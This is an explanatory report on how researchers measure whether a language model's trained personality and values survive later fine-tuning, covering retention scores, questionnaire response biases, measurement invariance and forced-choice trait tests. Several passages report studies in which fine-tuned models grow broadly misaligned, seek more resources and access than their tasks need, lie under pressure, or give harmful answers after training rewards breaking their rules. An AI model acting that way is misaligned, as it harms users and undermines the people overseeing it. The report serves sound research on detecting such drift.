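# Measuring Whether a Language Model's Personality and Values Survive Fine-Tuning

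## What it means to check whether a trained character survived

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train the underlying language models to have a character, meaning the traits, values and manner a model shows without being told to in a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions). Developers usually train the model further, for example to improve its programming or to handle a company's customer service, and each round changes the network that produced the character. To find out whether the character survived, researchers measure it at several points in training.

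Checking whether a trained character survived means measuring retention, which is how much of a trained trait remains at a later point, according to a stated instrument. A model may still describe itself as frank after it has stopped giving frank answers, so reporting that "the character survived" is incomplete without saying which instrument was used.

### How a model gets its character

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps, and developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. *THEATRON* (2026), a benchmark paper on how well models keep to a persona over long series of decisions, fine-tuned an open model called Qwen3-8B and saved a checkpoint every 20 steps. It then evaluated the checkpoint from step 100, which had the lowest error on held-out data.

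Language models first train on a large body of text, which teaches them to continue documents. Making them into assistants takes further training, usually with a mix of three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference optimization, takes pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more frequent. Researchers often run these methods with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of added ones.

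Character training is fine-tuning meant to give a model a chosen character. According to Lambert's 2026 lecture *An Introduction to Character Training*, it uses the usual training algorithms to shape traits, values and manner, and as of mid-2026 most of the work was still going on inside the leading labs. Character training often starts from a constitution, a written description of the character. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* is a long public example. Anthropic wrote it for its general-access models and acknowledges that some specialized models do not fully fit it.

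*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller example in which every step is public. It used eleven personas, each defined by a constitution of about ten first-person statements. The "flourishing" persona, for example, tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first. A teacher model answered prompts with the constitution in its instructions, and the student model answered the same prompts without it. DPO then trained the student to favor the teacher's answers over its own. Next, the student wrote about itself in 10,000 responses to reflective prompts (one asked for a Wikipedia-style biography) and 2,000 conversations in which it played both sides. Training ended with one pass of SFT on those 12,000 transcripts.

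Maiya and colleagues checked the result by testing which traits a model chooses to express. They also tried to get the trained models to break character by telling them to drop any role-play. This second check tests resistance to prompting, but not to further training. "Persona drift" can likewise mean change during a conversation or change from training. *ContextEcho* (2026) uses the term for change within one long coding session, and 17 of the 23 models it covers shifted noticeably even though their weights stayed fixed. Below, drift means a change between two checkpoints on a stated measure, whether or not the change was wanted.

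### Why later training can change it

A model's character shares weights with its other abilities. The weights that help produce a frank answer about a business plan also help produce code and recipes, so an update that improves the model's code can also change how frank its answers are.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains a harmless case in which the company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had trained an optional "Nerdy" personality, and the reward for it happened to favor answers that mentioned creatures. The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions of goblins increased there, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. Goblins also appeared in the fine-tuning data of a later model, GPT-5.5, which had the same habit even though it never launched with the Nerdy setting.

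*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) lists several more serious cases, including fine-tuning on benign data that wears away a model's safety training. Narrow training on flawed data, such as insecure code, can produce broadly harmful behavior, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

Spillover of this kind seems to be an ordinary result of successful training. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned models on a persona in one domain and measured how often it appeared in others. On a suitable scale, the persona's rates inside and outside the training domain fell close to a straight line, which was the same for Qwen and Llama models. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along this line, so they reduced spillover only by learning the persona less well. For unsafe behavior, training only the later layers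 of the network reduced spillover while still teaching the behavior in the training domain.

Drift also depends on the amount and method of training. *Objective Matters* (2026) tracked "dark triad" traits such as narcissism during fine-tuning on harmless tasks. At small and medium training budgets, most shifts stayed within the margin of error, and clear drift appeared only at 400,000 to 800,000 tokens (word fragments). Two of the training objectives, including one that penalizes departures from the original model, produced almost no drift at any budget.

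A score can also fall during training and then recover. In *ACLArena* (2026), which concerns skills rather than character, a model's score on a search test fell from 45.2 to 14.6 after training moved on to e-commerce, and a final stage raised it to 33.5. A trait score could plausibly follow the same path, and someone who looked at only one later checkpoint would miss the dip or the recovery.

### The parts of a retention measurement

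Measuring retention requires running the same test on three checkpoints. The first, from before character training, shows how much of the trait the model already had. The second, the reference checkpoint, is saved just after character training and shows what that training achieved. The third is the model after whatever training came next. The test conditions, including question wording and sampling settings, are the same for all three. Retention is measured against the reference checkpoint rather than the constitution, because later training cannot remove a trait that character training never instilled.

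Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) ran this kind of experiment in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, using gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. Their constitutions included two odd preferences, one for six listed cheeses and one for America, which are easy to measure because the original model has neither. After character training, the models almost always picked the listed cheese and the American company. The models then went through further RL, some of which rewarded violating the constitution's other rules. The cheese preference mostly survived, but the preference for America often eroded, even in runs that still rewarded following the constitution. Because retention can differ this much between traits, it makes little sense to describe a model's retention without naming the trait.

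Matching the test conditions includes matching whether the model reasons before it answers. Some models write out their reasoning first, and operators can switch this off. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned one such model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and then tested whether it would take more resources or access than its tasks required. With reasoning on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a copy trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off, it declined the extra resources 30 percentage points less often than the copy did. Anyone who tested the reference checkpoint in one mode and the later checkpoint in the other would mistake the effect of the setting for a change in character.

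One number can sum up the three scores:

R = (later − before) / (reference − before)

Suppose a test of candor gives 50 before character training, 80 at the reference checkpoint and 65 after a later round of training. Character training added 30 points and 15 of them remain, so R, the share of the gain that survived, is (65 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 0.5. An R of 1 means that the whole gain survived, and an R of 0 means that the score is back where it began. R is above 1 if later training strengthened the trait, and below 0 if it pushed the score past its starting point in the other direction.

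This report uses R for convenience. It is not a standard measure in the field, but similar ones exist. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring the immediate gain over a reset condition, then measuring again after a delay and intervening experience. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) comes closer to R. It reports that the faint statistical evidence that a model has trained on particular documents keeps 70% of its original strength after SFT and 90% after DPO.

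Some details of that study also apply to measuring character. It put a control model through the same later training, so that the effects of that training alone could be subtracted. R doesn't make this correction, so if the later training would make any model more candid, R includes that increase as retention. The share retained also depended on the scale. At the end of post-training, nine-tenths of the raw effect remained, but only 77% of the standardized effect did. The documents that provided the evidence had also partly changed. Similarly, an average trait score could hold steady while the model became franker about money and more evasive about health.

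R becomes unstable when character training barely moved the score. If the three scores were 50, 54 and 52, R would again be 0.5, but an error of three points in the last score could put it anywhere from −0.25 to 1.25. In the first example, the same error moves R only between 0.4 and 0.6. Khursheed and colleagues' results include real cases. On MASK, a test of lying under pressure, their models improved partway through character training but were back near the original rate by the end, so R's denominator is almost zero. They also measured harmful answers to dangerous requests disguised as math problems. The original model gave them 8.1% of the time and the character-trained models at most 1.4%. Halfway through RL that rewarded such answers, the character-trained models had reached 60%. R would then be between −6 and −8, which is far harder to interpret than the raw percentages.

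### Instruments and their errors

Four kinds of instrument supply the scores, and candor can show what each would record.

- A self-report questionnaire records how strongly the model agrees with statements about itself, such as "I tell people things they would rather not hear."
- A behavioral probe might present a hopeful user's business plan with a fatal error in it, and record whether the reply mentions the error.
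- A judge model, a second language model with a scoring rubric, reads the model's replies to many prompts and gives each a score for candor.
- A readout from internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, records how far they lie along a trait direction, here the direction that separates candid responses from evasive ones.

Any of these can be unreliable or invalid. Reliability is how consistently an instrument gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed, and validity is whether it measures the trait its users think it measures. Kaplan compares an instrument to a laboratory scale, which should give the same reading each time it weighs the same object and should also read a 100-gram weight as 100 grams. A questionnaire could return an identical candor score every time and still measure only a habit of talking about candor. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan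 and de Valois-Franklin, 2026), a conceptual paper, gives the example of a model that writes "I may be wrong" while its confidence still matches its accuracy poorly.

Validity is the harder of the two to establish, because there is no known amount of candor to check a measurement against. Kaplan instead fine-tuned models on data with known shares of harmful advice and checked whether the scores changed with the share.

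Reliability is easier to check. The noise floor is the difference an instrument shows between repeated measurements of an unchanged model, and Kaplan measured it by putting every question to the same model twice. On the questions about resources and access, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points, so a two-point drop between checkpoints would mean very little on that instrument. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers rather than from the scoring, so adding questions would reduce it more than using a better judge. Repeating the questions doesn't show how much results vary between training runs, which requires repeating the training. Kaplan's repeat training runs with a different random seed agreed within their margins of error, but Khursheed and colleagues ran character training only once per constitution.

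In *THEATRON*, describing the same persona in different words led to detectably different actions in 20 of 24 comparisons. Still, in 15 of 16 tests, actions differed more between personas than between paraphrases of one persona. Drift in a retention test should likewise be larger than any change that rephrasing a question would produce before it counts as a change in character.

### Comparing models and following one model

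Much of the evidence on these instruments comes from comparing different finished models. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 and found that scores on different alignment tests correlated only weakly, at 0.107 on average. This correlation measures whether models that do well on one test tend to do well on another. Retention concerns changes in one model over time, and the relationship between test scores can be different within one model than across models. Finished models also differ in size, data and maker all at once, whereas two checkpoints from one run differ only by the training in between.

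Tracking one model through training requires access to its intermediate checkpoints. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed OLMo-3, an open model, through its SFT, DPO and RL checkpoints and found that trait directions from early in pretraining still steered the finished assistant. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic took snapshots of a small Claude model, some of them trained on documents about Claude's constitution, and tested them repeatedly during later RL. The gains from the documents persisted. However, that RL rewarded harmlessness, so it pushed in much the same direction as the constitution. A character should be more likely to survive such training than training that pushes against it.

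Jagadeesh and colleagues also made this second kind of comparison. They fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice, one of which had first been trained with RL on beneficial traits such as truthfulness. That model's score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, while the other's fell by 0.36. But the other model had not been through any RL, and they acknowledge that a long course of RL on anything might have made existing behavior harder to change.

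## Personality and values questionnaires given to successive checkpoints

The simplest way to score a checkpoint's character is to have it fill in a questionnaire about itself. Researchers mostly use questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people.

### How a model fills in a questionnaire

A questionnaire consists of short statements, called items, each with a rating scale. Most use a Likert scale, a row of ordered options such as 1 for "disagree strongly" up to 5 for "agree strongly". Three questionnaires come up repeatedly in this research:

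- The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 items. It covers the five broad traits that many psychologists use to describe personality: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset).
- The IPIP-NEO covers the same five traits in more detail, with 120 or 300 items.
- The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) covers values. It has 30 scored items, six for each of five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Its scale runs from 0 to 5.

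A program sends the items to the model and records the answers. Often each item goes into a fresh conversation, so earlier answers cannot influence later ones. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, did this with 56 models. They set the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so each model gave its most probable answer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, let the answers vary and gave each questionnaire five times, which yields an average and a spread.

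Matching the test conditions also means treating refusals the same way at every checkpoint. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing against giving AI systems tests made for humans, counted refusals as the neutral option. If later training taught a model to reply that it has no personality, this rule would pull all its scores toward the middle of the scale, and the model would seem to have lost its trained character.

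The questionnaire items "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" both measure neuroticism, but agreeing with the second indicates less of it. Psychologists call items like the second reverse-keyed and items like the first forward-keyed. On a scale from 1 to 5, the scorer replaces the answer to a reverse-keyed item with 6 minus that answer, then averages the scores for all the items that measure a trait.

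### Changes in response style

Reverse-keyed items help to separate a trait from a response style, which is a habit of answering in a certain way whatever the item says. But the average score can hide a large change in style. Suppose a model answers two neuroticism items, one of them reverse-keyed, on a scale from 1 to 5. If it answers 3 to both at the reference checkpoint and 5 to both after further training, its average is 3 each time, because the 5 on the reverse-keyed item is scored as 1.

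| | Reference checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to "I worry about things" | 3 | 5 |
| Answer to "I keep my cool" | 3 | 5 |
| Second answer after reversal | 3 | 1 |
| Neuroticism score (average of rows 1 and 3) | 3 | 3 |

The score has not changed, so it does not show that both answers moved from the middle of the scale to one end and now contradict each other.

Meyer and colleagues give formulas that recover the missing information. Let F be the average answer to the forward-keyed items, and V the average answer to the reverse-keyed items before reversal. On a scale with its midpoint at 3:

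trait = 3 + (F − V) / 2

response bias = (F + V) / 2 − 3

In the example, the trait is 3 both times, but the response bias rises from 0 to 2. The bias cancels out of the score because there is one forward-keyed item and one reverse-keyed item. With only forward-keyed items, the score would have risen from 3 to 5 and looked like a large rise in neuroticism. If a share p of the items are reverse-keyed, a change in bias moves the score by (1 − 2p) times that change. On a scale with six forward-keyed and two reverse-keyed items, a one-point rise in bias would therefore raise the score by half a point.

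Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. If real differences in a trait drive the answers, respondents who agree more with the forward-keyed items should agree less with the reverse-keyed ones. Agreement with the two kinds of item was negatively correlated across people (−0.69 to −0.82 for the five traits) but positively correlated across models (0.61 to 0.81). Meyer and colleagues estimate that response bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people. Five models gave the same number to every item. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, were less biased than the open ones but more biased than the average person.

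The same bias can inflate a questionnaire's apparent reliability. A model that favors high numbers will agree with every item on a scale with no reverse-keyed items, which makes the scale look very consistent. Psychologists often use Cronbach's alpha to check whether answers to the items for a trait rise and fall together, and values above about 0.8 usually count as good. Across 29 personality and risk-taking scales, the models' alphas were 0.85 to 0.96 on scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, but the agreement between items fell to about zero on balanced scales.

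These percentages come from finished models and may not hold for two checkpoints of one model. Character training may change a trait by much more than two ordinary assistants differ. Meyer and colleagues also found that a model's bias was fairly stable within one questionnaire. If later training doesn't change the bias, subtracting one checkpoint's score from the other's cancels it. Otherwise the bias distorts the comparison, and the trait score alone isn't enough to tell whether this has happened.

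### Agreement, option order and social approval

In people, the best-known response style is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey states. Language models do not reliably share it. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, rephrased classification questions about legal texts. A neutral version offered two options, such as "valid" and "void", and other versions asked for a yes or no. In English, the yes/no wording raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203% across five models. When Braun asked whether the model *disagreed*, so that "no" now meant agreement, four of the five still gave more "no" answers than the neutral version implied, which shows a bias toward the word "no" itself rather than toward disagreement. Results in German and Polish showed no consistent pattern.

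Newer models differ in the direction of their bias. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some current models strongly inclined toward "yes" and others toward "no". Meyer and colleagues likewise found biases toward both ends of the scale. A researcher therefore can't apply a standard correction for this kind of agreeableness and has to estimate the bias separately at each checkpoint.

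The order of the options can also affect the answers. *Large language model psychometrics*, a systematic review by Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), describes earlier work on political opinion surveys in which models favored whichever option was labeled "A". Once the researchers corrected for this, the answers were close to random. *Stance Drift* (2026), which studies how AI changes the opinions in people's messages, found a smaller effect. Reversing the order from agree–disagree to disagree–agree moved its overall measure only from 0.570 to 0.584. This is weaker reassurance for a single trait score, because individual answers can change in both directions and leave the overall figure unchanged. Meyer and colleagues found that reversing the options for every item did not remove the response bias in their experiments. They suggest reversing the scale for only half the items, which nobody had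 yet tried.

Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that others would approve of, is harder to remove. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that models skew toward favorable traits, with higher extraversion and lower neuroticism. Models also avoided claiming less respectable values such as hedonism when asked directly, but expressed them when prompted indirectly. Without any personality instructions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in *BIG5-CHAT* had a similarly favorable profile, scoring 4.4 for openness and conscientiousness and 4.6 for agreeableness on the BFI's five-point scale. Those scores could reflect social desirability, or training that actually made the model cooperative.

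Balanced keying does not correct for a model's tendency to give socially approved answers. The approved answer to "I keep my cool" is yes and to "I worry about things" is no, so a model giving approved answers scores the same as one with low neuroticism. This matters for retention because most constitutions describe an admirable character. A model could keep claiming honesty after later training only because honesty is the approved answer. The odd preferences that Khursheed and colleagues trained, such as the one for six cheeses, avoid much of this problem, since a model seeking social approval has little reason to name a particular cheese.

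### Whether questionnaires register personality training

Training a model on a personality can change its questionnaire scores a great deal. Li and colleagues generated 100,000 short dialogues whose replies expressed a high or low level of one Big Five trait, and trained Llama 3 models on them. Before this training, the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model scored about 3.0 on every trait in the Big Five Inventory. After supervised fine-tuning, its scores averaged 4.8 when the target was high and 2.0 when it was low. After direct preference optimization, the averages were 4.6 and 1.6.

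However, much of that change may have come from the test prompt. Li and colleagues tested the trained models with instructions that named the trait and the level, as the training data had. Given such instructions, the untrained model already averaged 4.7 and 2.0, almost the same as the SFT model. The larger model shows a somewhat clearer benefit from training, with low-trait scores averaging 1.3 after SFT against 1.6 from instructions alone. The original 8-billion-parameter model may also have had no measurable profile to begin with, since a model that always picked the middle option would score 3.0 on everything too.

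The large model's high-trait scores averaged 5.0, the top of the scale, both before and after training. If a reference checkpoint scores 5.0, the questionnaire cannot detect any later strengthening of the trait and may also miss some weakening.

Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, tested whether training makes a model's questionnaire answers more stable and whether it produces the intended personality. They fine-tuned five models of various sizes (two Gemma models, two Llama models and GPT-3.5) on 2,467 personal essays averaging about 770 words. Each essay's author was labeled high or low on each of the Big Five traits. They used SFT to train the models to write an author's essay when given that author's profile. For the open models, they also tried DPO and ORPO, a related method that combines preference training with supervised training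 in one step. Both methods trained the models to prefer an essay by an author with the requested profile over one by an author with a different profile. A second version of each experiment added about half of the questionnaire's items, with suitable answers, to the training prompts.

The researchers asked the model to take on each of the 32 possible combinations of high and low traits. For each combination, the model wrote an essay in character and then answered IPIP-NEO items. The researchers also compared asking for ratings as numbers, as words such as "slightly agree", and as letters. This comparison matters because, according to Ye and colleagues' review, models often answer consistently within one personality test but give different answers when the prompt changes.

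The answers became less variable after SFT. Depending on the model and the format, the variance of the ratings was 1.52 to 1.91 before training and 1.19 to 1.46 after SFT. Rajput and colleagues put the reduction at roughly 15% to 33% and conclude that fine-tuning makes questionnaires more reliable. They extend this conclusion to preference training, but the variances they publish cover only SFT, in four of the five models.

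The variances for the three formats also moved closer together in most cases. For GPT-3.5, for example, they ranged from 1.52 to 1.81 before training and from 1.23 to 1.30 after SFT on the essays. But the gap widened slightly for Gemma-2-2B after the same training.

The lower variance is less clearly a good sign. Rajput and colleagues calculated it over the 32 requested personalities, and a model that followed those requests faithfully would answer very differently for different personalities, so its variance should be high. Lower variance could mean that either the wording of the question or the requested personality had less influence on the answers.

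No model was clearly more accurate than guessing. An attempt succeeded if the model's scores fell on the correct side of 3 for all five traits. In 32 attempts, guessing would succeed once on average, and no model succeeded more than three times. Gemma-7B succeeded three times before the study's fine-tuning, twice after SFT, and once after either form of preference training. Adding questionnaire items to the training data or using versions of the models without safety training made little difference. A model that guessed would succeed three or more times about 8% of the time, so a few such results are to be expected in a study with dozens of model versions.

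Matching all five traits is a demanding test. A model that got each trait right 60% of the time would match the whole profile only about 8% of the time, if its errors were independent. Rajput and colleagues found better results on individual traits, similar to those in earlier work. Still, the fine-tuned models gave more consistent answers without expressing the intended personality any better, so a drop in variance after training is poor evidence that training has instilled a character. The study also tested personalities named in the prompt rather than a model's default character.

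### Answers that move to the ends of the scale

An average can also miss a change in how extreme the answers are. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, looked at this in GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models. They compared each original model with two fine-tuned versions, one trained on insecure code, which tends to cause emergent misalignment, and the other on secure code, to control for the general effects of fine-tuning.

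Each version answered the MFQ while playing 100 different people, including "a senior tour guide specialized in Himalayan flora". The researchers put every question to every persona ten times at a temperature of 0.1, giving about 30,000 ratings per version. They summarized the ratings with two measures.

Susceptibility measures how much the answers differ between personas. For each question, the researchers take each persona's average answer and calculate the standard deviation of those averages. Susceptibility is the mean of these standard deviations over all questions:

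susceptibility = mean over questions of SD(persona averages)

If there were only two personas, and they averaged 2 and 4 on a question, that question would contribute 1. If their averages moved to 0 and 5, it would contribute 2.5.

Robustness measures how well an answer repeats when the same persona gets the same question again:

robustness = 1 / (mean over persona–question pairs of SD(repeated answers))

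A robustness loss of 75% therefore means that the typical spread of repeated answers has become four times as large.

The researchers repeated the GPT-4o experiment with the BFI, and the results from the two questionnaires can be compared. The alignment score in the last row comes from a judge model's ratings of answers to open-ended questions, given without a persona.

| GPT-4o | Original | After secure code | After insecure code |
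|---|---|---|---|
| MFQ answers at either end of the scale | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| BFI answers at either end of the scale | 29.8% | 27.1% | 60.4% |
| Change in BFI susceptibility | – | +1% | +88% |
| Change in BFI robustness | – | −57% | −77% |
| Alignment score (0–100) | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |

Fine-tuning on insecure code roughly doubled the share of extreme answers on the BFI, while fine-tuning on secure code left it almost unchanged. Repeated answers became less stable in both cases, so most of the loss of robustness seems to come from fine-tuning itself. Large jumps between repeated answers were much more common after insecure code, however. On the MFQ, answers jumped by at least four points, nearly the whole length of the scale, in 109 of 3,000 persona–question pairs after insecure code, compared with 2 pairs after secure code and none before fine-tuning.

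Costa and Vicente take these results as evidence that fine-tuning on insecure code damages the model's ability to represent different characters and keep them distinct. They ruled out some simpler explanations. None of the four models lost a detectable amount of general knowledge. All three versions of GPT-4o scored 300 out of 300 on a lookup task that required the same kind of one-number answer, so the insecure version could still follow the response instructions.

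The results may also reflect a change in response style. Both measures are calculated separately for each question, and reversing an item's scale leaves them unchanged. They would therefore change in the same way whether a persona became more extreme in its traits or simply gave higher numbers to everything. The BFI includes reverse-keyed items, so analyzing those separately from the other items could help to tell these explanations apart.

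The effect of fine-tuning on secure code also varied by questionnaire. It raised GPT-4o's share of extreme answers from 19% to 48% on the MFQ but slightly lowered it on the BFI. A researcher who used only the MFQ might conclude that harmless training had made the model's answers much cruder, an effect that hardly appears on the BFI.

The models' answers without a persona are closer to a retention test. After fine-tuning on insecure code, most of the models rated all five moral concerns high, and more alike than before. Care and fairness stayed high even though the models' open-ended answers had become less aligned. When the original models played cruel characters, their care and fairness scores fell sharply. Costa and Vicente think this suggests that the misaligned models had lost moral distinctions rather than adopted a villain's values. But a higher rating means more moral concern on every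 scored MFQ item, so a general preference for high numbers would produce a similar profile. After fine-tuning on insecure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the top rating in 75% of its role-played answers, up from 32%. Costa and Vicente left it out of the main analysis because both kinds of fine-tuning badly disrupted its open-ended answers.

### Why a change in the average is ambiguous

These cases share a difficulty that psychologists face when comparing groups of people. If two countries have different average scores on a questionnaire, the people may differ in the trait, or the items may work differently in the two languages. Measurement invariance rules out the second possibility. Sühr and colleagues call a questionnaire invariant if people with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. In a test of retention, the two groups are the two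 checkpoints.

Sühr and colleagues use a simple equation for how an answer comes about:

X = α + λξ + ε

Here X is the answer to an item and ξ is the level of the trait, which nobody can observe directly. The loading, λ, is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. The intercept, α, is the item's baseline, and ε is random noise. Averaging out the noise, the change in an item's score between the reference checkpoint and a later one is:

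change = (α_later − α_ref) + (λ_later ξ_later − λ_ref ξ_ref)

If α and λ are the same at both checkpoints, this reduces to λ(ξ_later − ξ_ref), and a change in the score reflects a change in the trait. If α or λ differs, the score can change even though the trait has not, and a change in the trait can go undetected.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on customer-service conversations full of phrases like "I'm always happy to help". The model may then agree more strongly with an item about being helpful, because the item resembles its training data. This would raise the item's α without making the model more agreeable in other respects. Character training can have the same effect. The recipe in *Open Character Training* includes thousands of responses in which the model writes about itself, which could change its answers to self-descriptive items more than its other behavior. The reference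 score would then be too high from the start.

Sühr and colleagues make a related argument about MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Fine-tuning a model on legal questions would raise its overall score, but it would be absurd to call the model more intelligent in general. They conclude that researchers cannot assume invariance even between two language models.

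Their worked example compares GPT-4, a model from 2023, with people. Among people, answers to the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" have a loading of 0.60 on openness, so the trait accounts for about 36% of the variation in the answers. When GPT-4 answered the same questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, and the trait accounted for about 6%. The item evidently did not relate to openness in GPT-4 as it does in people, but that doesn't settle whether it would relate to openness in the same way at two checkpoints of one model.

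In principle, researchers can test this by fitting the equation separately to each checkpoint's answers and comparing the estimates of α and λ. Even if the loadings are equal, a change in α can look like a change in the trait. The method also needs answers that vary, and models often give the same answer every time. Sühr and colleagues had to drop 18 of the questionnaire's 60 items for this reason. Researchers can create variation by giving the model personas, but the questionnaire may work differently for those personas than for the model's default character.

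A cruder check is to look at each item separately. If neuroticism has really increased, agreement should rise for most of the forward-keyed items and fall for most of the reverse-keyed ones. A change that is confined to a few items, or that goes in the same direction for both kinds, more likely comes from the wording or the response style. Even a change that passes this check could reflect social desirability.

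### What questionnaires do well

Questionnaires remain useful partly because they cost so little. Braun asked GPT-4o about 38,000 questions for $12.38. At that rate, giving the 300-item IPIP-NEO ten times would cost about a dollar per checkpoint, so a developer could afford to test every checkpoint from a training run instead of only the first and last. Testing them all would reveal a temporary dip in questionnaire scores, like the kind *ACLArena* found in skills.

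Questionnaires are also easy to repeat. The items and scoring rules are fixed, and a program can read the answers without a judge model, whose own errors or updates might affect the results. Across Li and colleagues' five repetitions, most trait scores varied by about 0.1 points or less on the five-point scale.

The answers do respond to some kinds of training, including training on subjects that the questionnaire doesn't mention. Costa and Vicente fine-tuned two Qwen models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports, with good medical advice as a control. The more a model's alignment score fell, the more its susceptibility on the MFQ tended to rise, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.96 for the two models. However, each correlation rests on only four training sets, and several of the increases were small compared with their margins of error. An average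 trait score would not have recorded the shift, because it appeared in how the answers were spread across personas.

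## Behavioral tests and forced choices

Questionnaires record what a model says about itself, which can stay the same while its behavior changes. A behavioral probe is a task that reveals a trait without asking the model about it. To test honesty, for example, researchers can give a model a reason to lie and check whether it does.

Questionnaires and behavioral tests both examine text the model produces, but they require researchers to make different assumptions. Agreement with "I tell people things they would rather not hear" is evidence of candor only if the model describes itself accurately. A reply that points out a fatal error in a user's business plan is itself candid, though it may reveal little about the model's candor on other subjects.

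Many probes are forced choices, in which the model has to pick one of a few options. A program can count these choices, whereas longer replies usually need a judge model, whose errors affect the result. Some probes come from psychology, such as the Columbia Card Task, a card game that measures risk-taking. Researchers designed the probes below for language models.

### Choosing one of two traits

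Maiya and colleagues built a forced-choice test that covers many traits at once. They say it measures revealed preferences, which are preferences shown by what someone chooses rather than by what they say.

In each trial, the system prompt names two traits, such as "blunt" and "gentle", and tells the model to respond in the manner of one of them without saying which. The model then answers an ordinary message from a collection of real chatbot conversations, and a judge model decides which trait the answer shows. The researchers drew random pairs from a list of 144 one-word traits and collected 25,000 judgments.

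They turned these judgments into Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess. Each trait has a rating, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often the model will choose one trait over the other:

expected wins for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

After each choice, both ratings change according to how surprising the result was:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected wins)

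The result is 1 for the chosen trait and 0 for the other, and K scales how much the ratings change. Suppose that K is 32 and that "blunt" and "gentle" both start at 1,000. Each has an expected score of 0.5, so if the model chooses "gentle", that trait rises to 1,016 and "blunt" falls to 984. If "gentle" later reaches 1,200 and is paired with a trait rated 1,000, the formula gives it a 76% chance of winning. A win would add about 8 points to its rating, and a loss would subtract about 24.

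Elo scores can rank the traits even when each pair is tested only a few times. The 144 traits form 10,296 pairs, so each pair came up only two or three times on average, but each trait appeared in about 350 choices.

Before character training, the three models in the study had different preferences. Qwen leaned toward "methodical" and "formal", Llama toward "colloquial", and Gemma's highest-rated trait under one wording was "anxious". The rank correlation between the models, which is 1 when two models rank the traits in the same order, averaged 0.44. Training on the "loving" constitution made their preferences more similar, raising the average to 0.87. The scores also spread out, which means the models chose more consistently.

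The test can also distinguish similar characters. The "loving" and "flourishing" constitutions both made models less likely to choose traits such as "arrogant", but "flourishing" put more weight on ethics and less on flattery. The constitutions describe only what the model should be like, so the drop in opposing traits suggests the models learned more than the listed statements.

Maiya and colleagues ran this test before and after character training but not after any further training. To measure retention, a researcher could repeat it at a later checkpoint and correlate the new ranking with the one from the reference checkpoint. They would also need to compare the spread of the scores. If every score moved halfway back toward 1,000, the preferences would be much weaker, but the order of the traits would not change and the correlation would still be 1.

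The spread could also narrow without preferences weakening. If the later checkpoint followed system prompts less reliably, many of its replies would show neither trait clearly, and the judge's decisions would be closer to guesses. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, also wrote the example responses for character training, so it may be especially good at spotting its own version of a trait. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this risk of circularity and recommend checking the results with human raters and other judge models.

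### Opinions on contested questions

Developers may also want to know whether a model still takes the same positions on political and moral questions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked such positions through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. They took questions that people in 75 countries had asked chatbots, removed the purely factual ones, and kept 50 on each of 11 topics, including abortion and immigration ("Should we close the gates and stop immigration?").

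This design is close to self-report because the question asks for an opinion, but the model answers in its own words, as it would for a user, instead of rating itself. At each checkpoint, the researchers collected five answers to every question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. The researchers averaged these probabilities for each topic and treated the three resulting numbers as the model's value on it. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications by hand and agreed with 92% of them.

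They measured change in two ways. Drift magnitude is the difference in a stance's average probability between two checkpoints:

drift magnitude = probability at the later checkpoint − probability at the earlier one

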